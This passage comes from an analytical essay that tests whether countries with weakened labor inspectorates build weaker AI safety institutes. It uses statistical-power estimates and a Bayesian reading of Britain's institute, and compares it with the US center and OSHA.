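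Adding more institutes to the test would help only a little. The international network of AI safety institutes began in 2024 with ten members, including the European Commission. With ten, the correlation would have to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant, but the small model predicts 0.25 if specific capacity dominates. Countries with institutes are also mostly rich and interested in AI, so the differences in general capacity that the test is meant to detect are smaller.

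A better comparison would include countries that have no institute. A researcher could check whether members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of 38 mostly rich countries, were less likely to have founded an AI institute by 2026 if they lost labor inspectors between 2010 and 2020. This comparison would still detect only a correlation of about 0.44 or more. It would also need to account for the size of each country's AI industry, because a government with no large AI companies has less to test.

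### What the British case can show

After a decade of cuts to its labor inspectorate, Britain built what is probably the world's best-funded AI safety institute in under three years. This one case disproves any claim that a state with a weakened labor inspectorate cannot build capacity for a new technology. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, who made AI safety a personal priority, decided to create the institute, which fits Bednar and Lewis's argument that leaders build the agencies they care about.

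Britain's case is much weaker evidence against a tendency. In the small model, even where specific capacity dominates, 42 percent of states with a below-average inspectorate have an above-average new agency, compared with 50 percent if the two were unrelated. A case like Britain's is therefore only about 1.2 times as likely if there is no link as if there is a weak one. Where general capacity dominates, the share falls to 23 percent, so such a case is about twice as likely if there is no link as if there is a strong one. If a strong link and no link seemed equally likely beforehand, Britain's case lowers the probability of a strong link to roughly one in three.

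OSHA is thinly staffed and the US center is small, which could suggest a link, but the center's troubles in 2026 came mostly from a quarrel with Anthropic and rivalry between officials, both unrelated to labor inspection. The slow hiring system and the 2025 cuts at NIST are more plausible as shared causes, but they explain only part of the center's weakness.

Britain's institute can find a dangerous flaw in a model, but it cannot order a company to fix it or inspect an employer that uses AI to set the pace of warehouse work. Those powers belong to existing regulators, which had been losing staff or had gone years without a budget increase. Together they received a one-time £10 million for AI, less than a sixth of what the institute gets every year.
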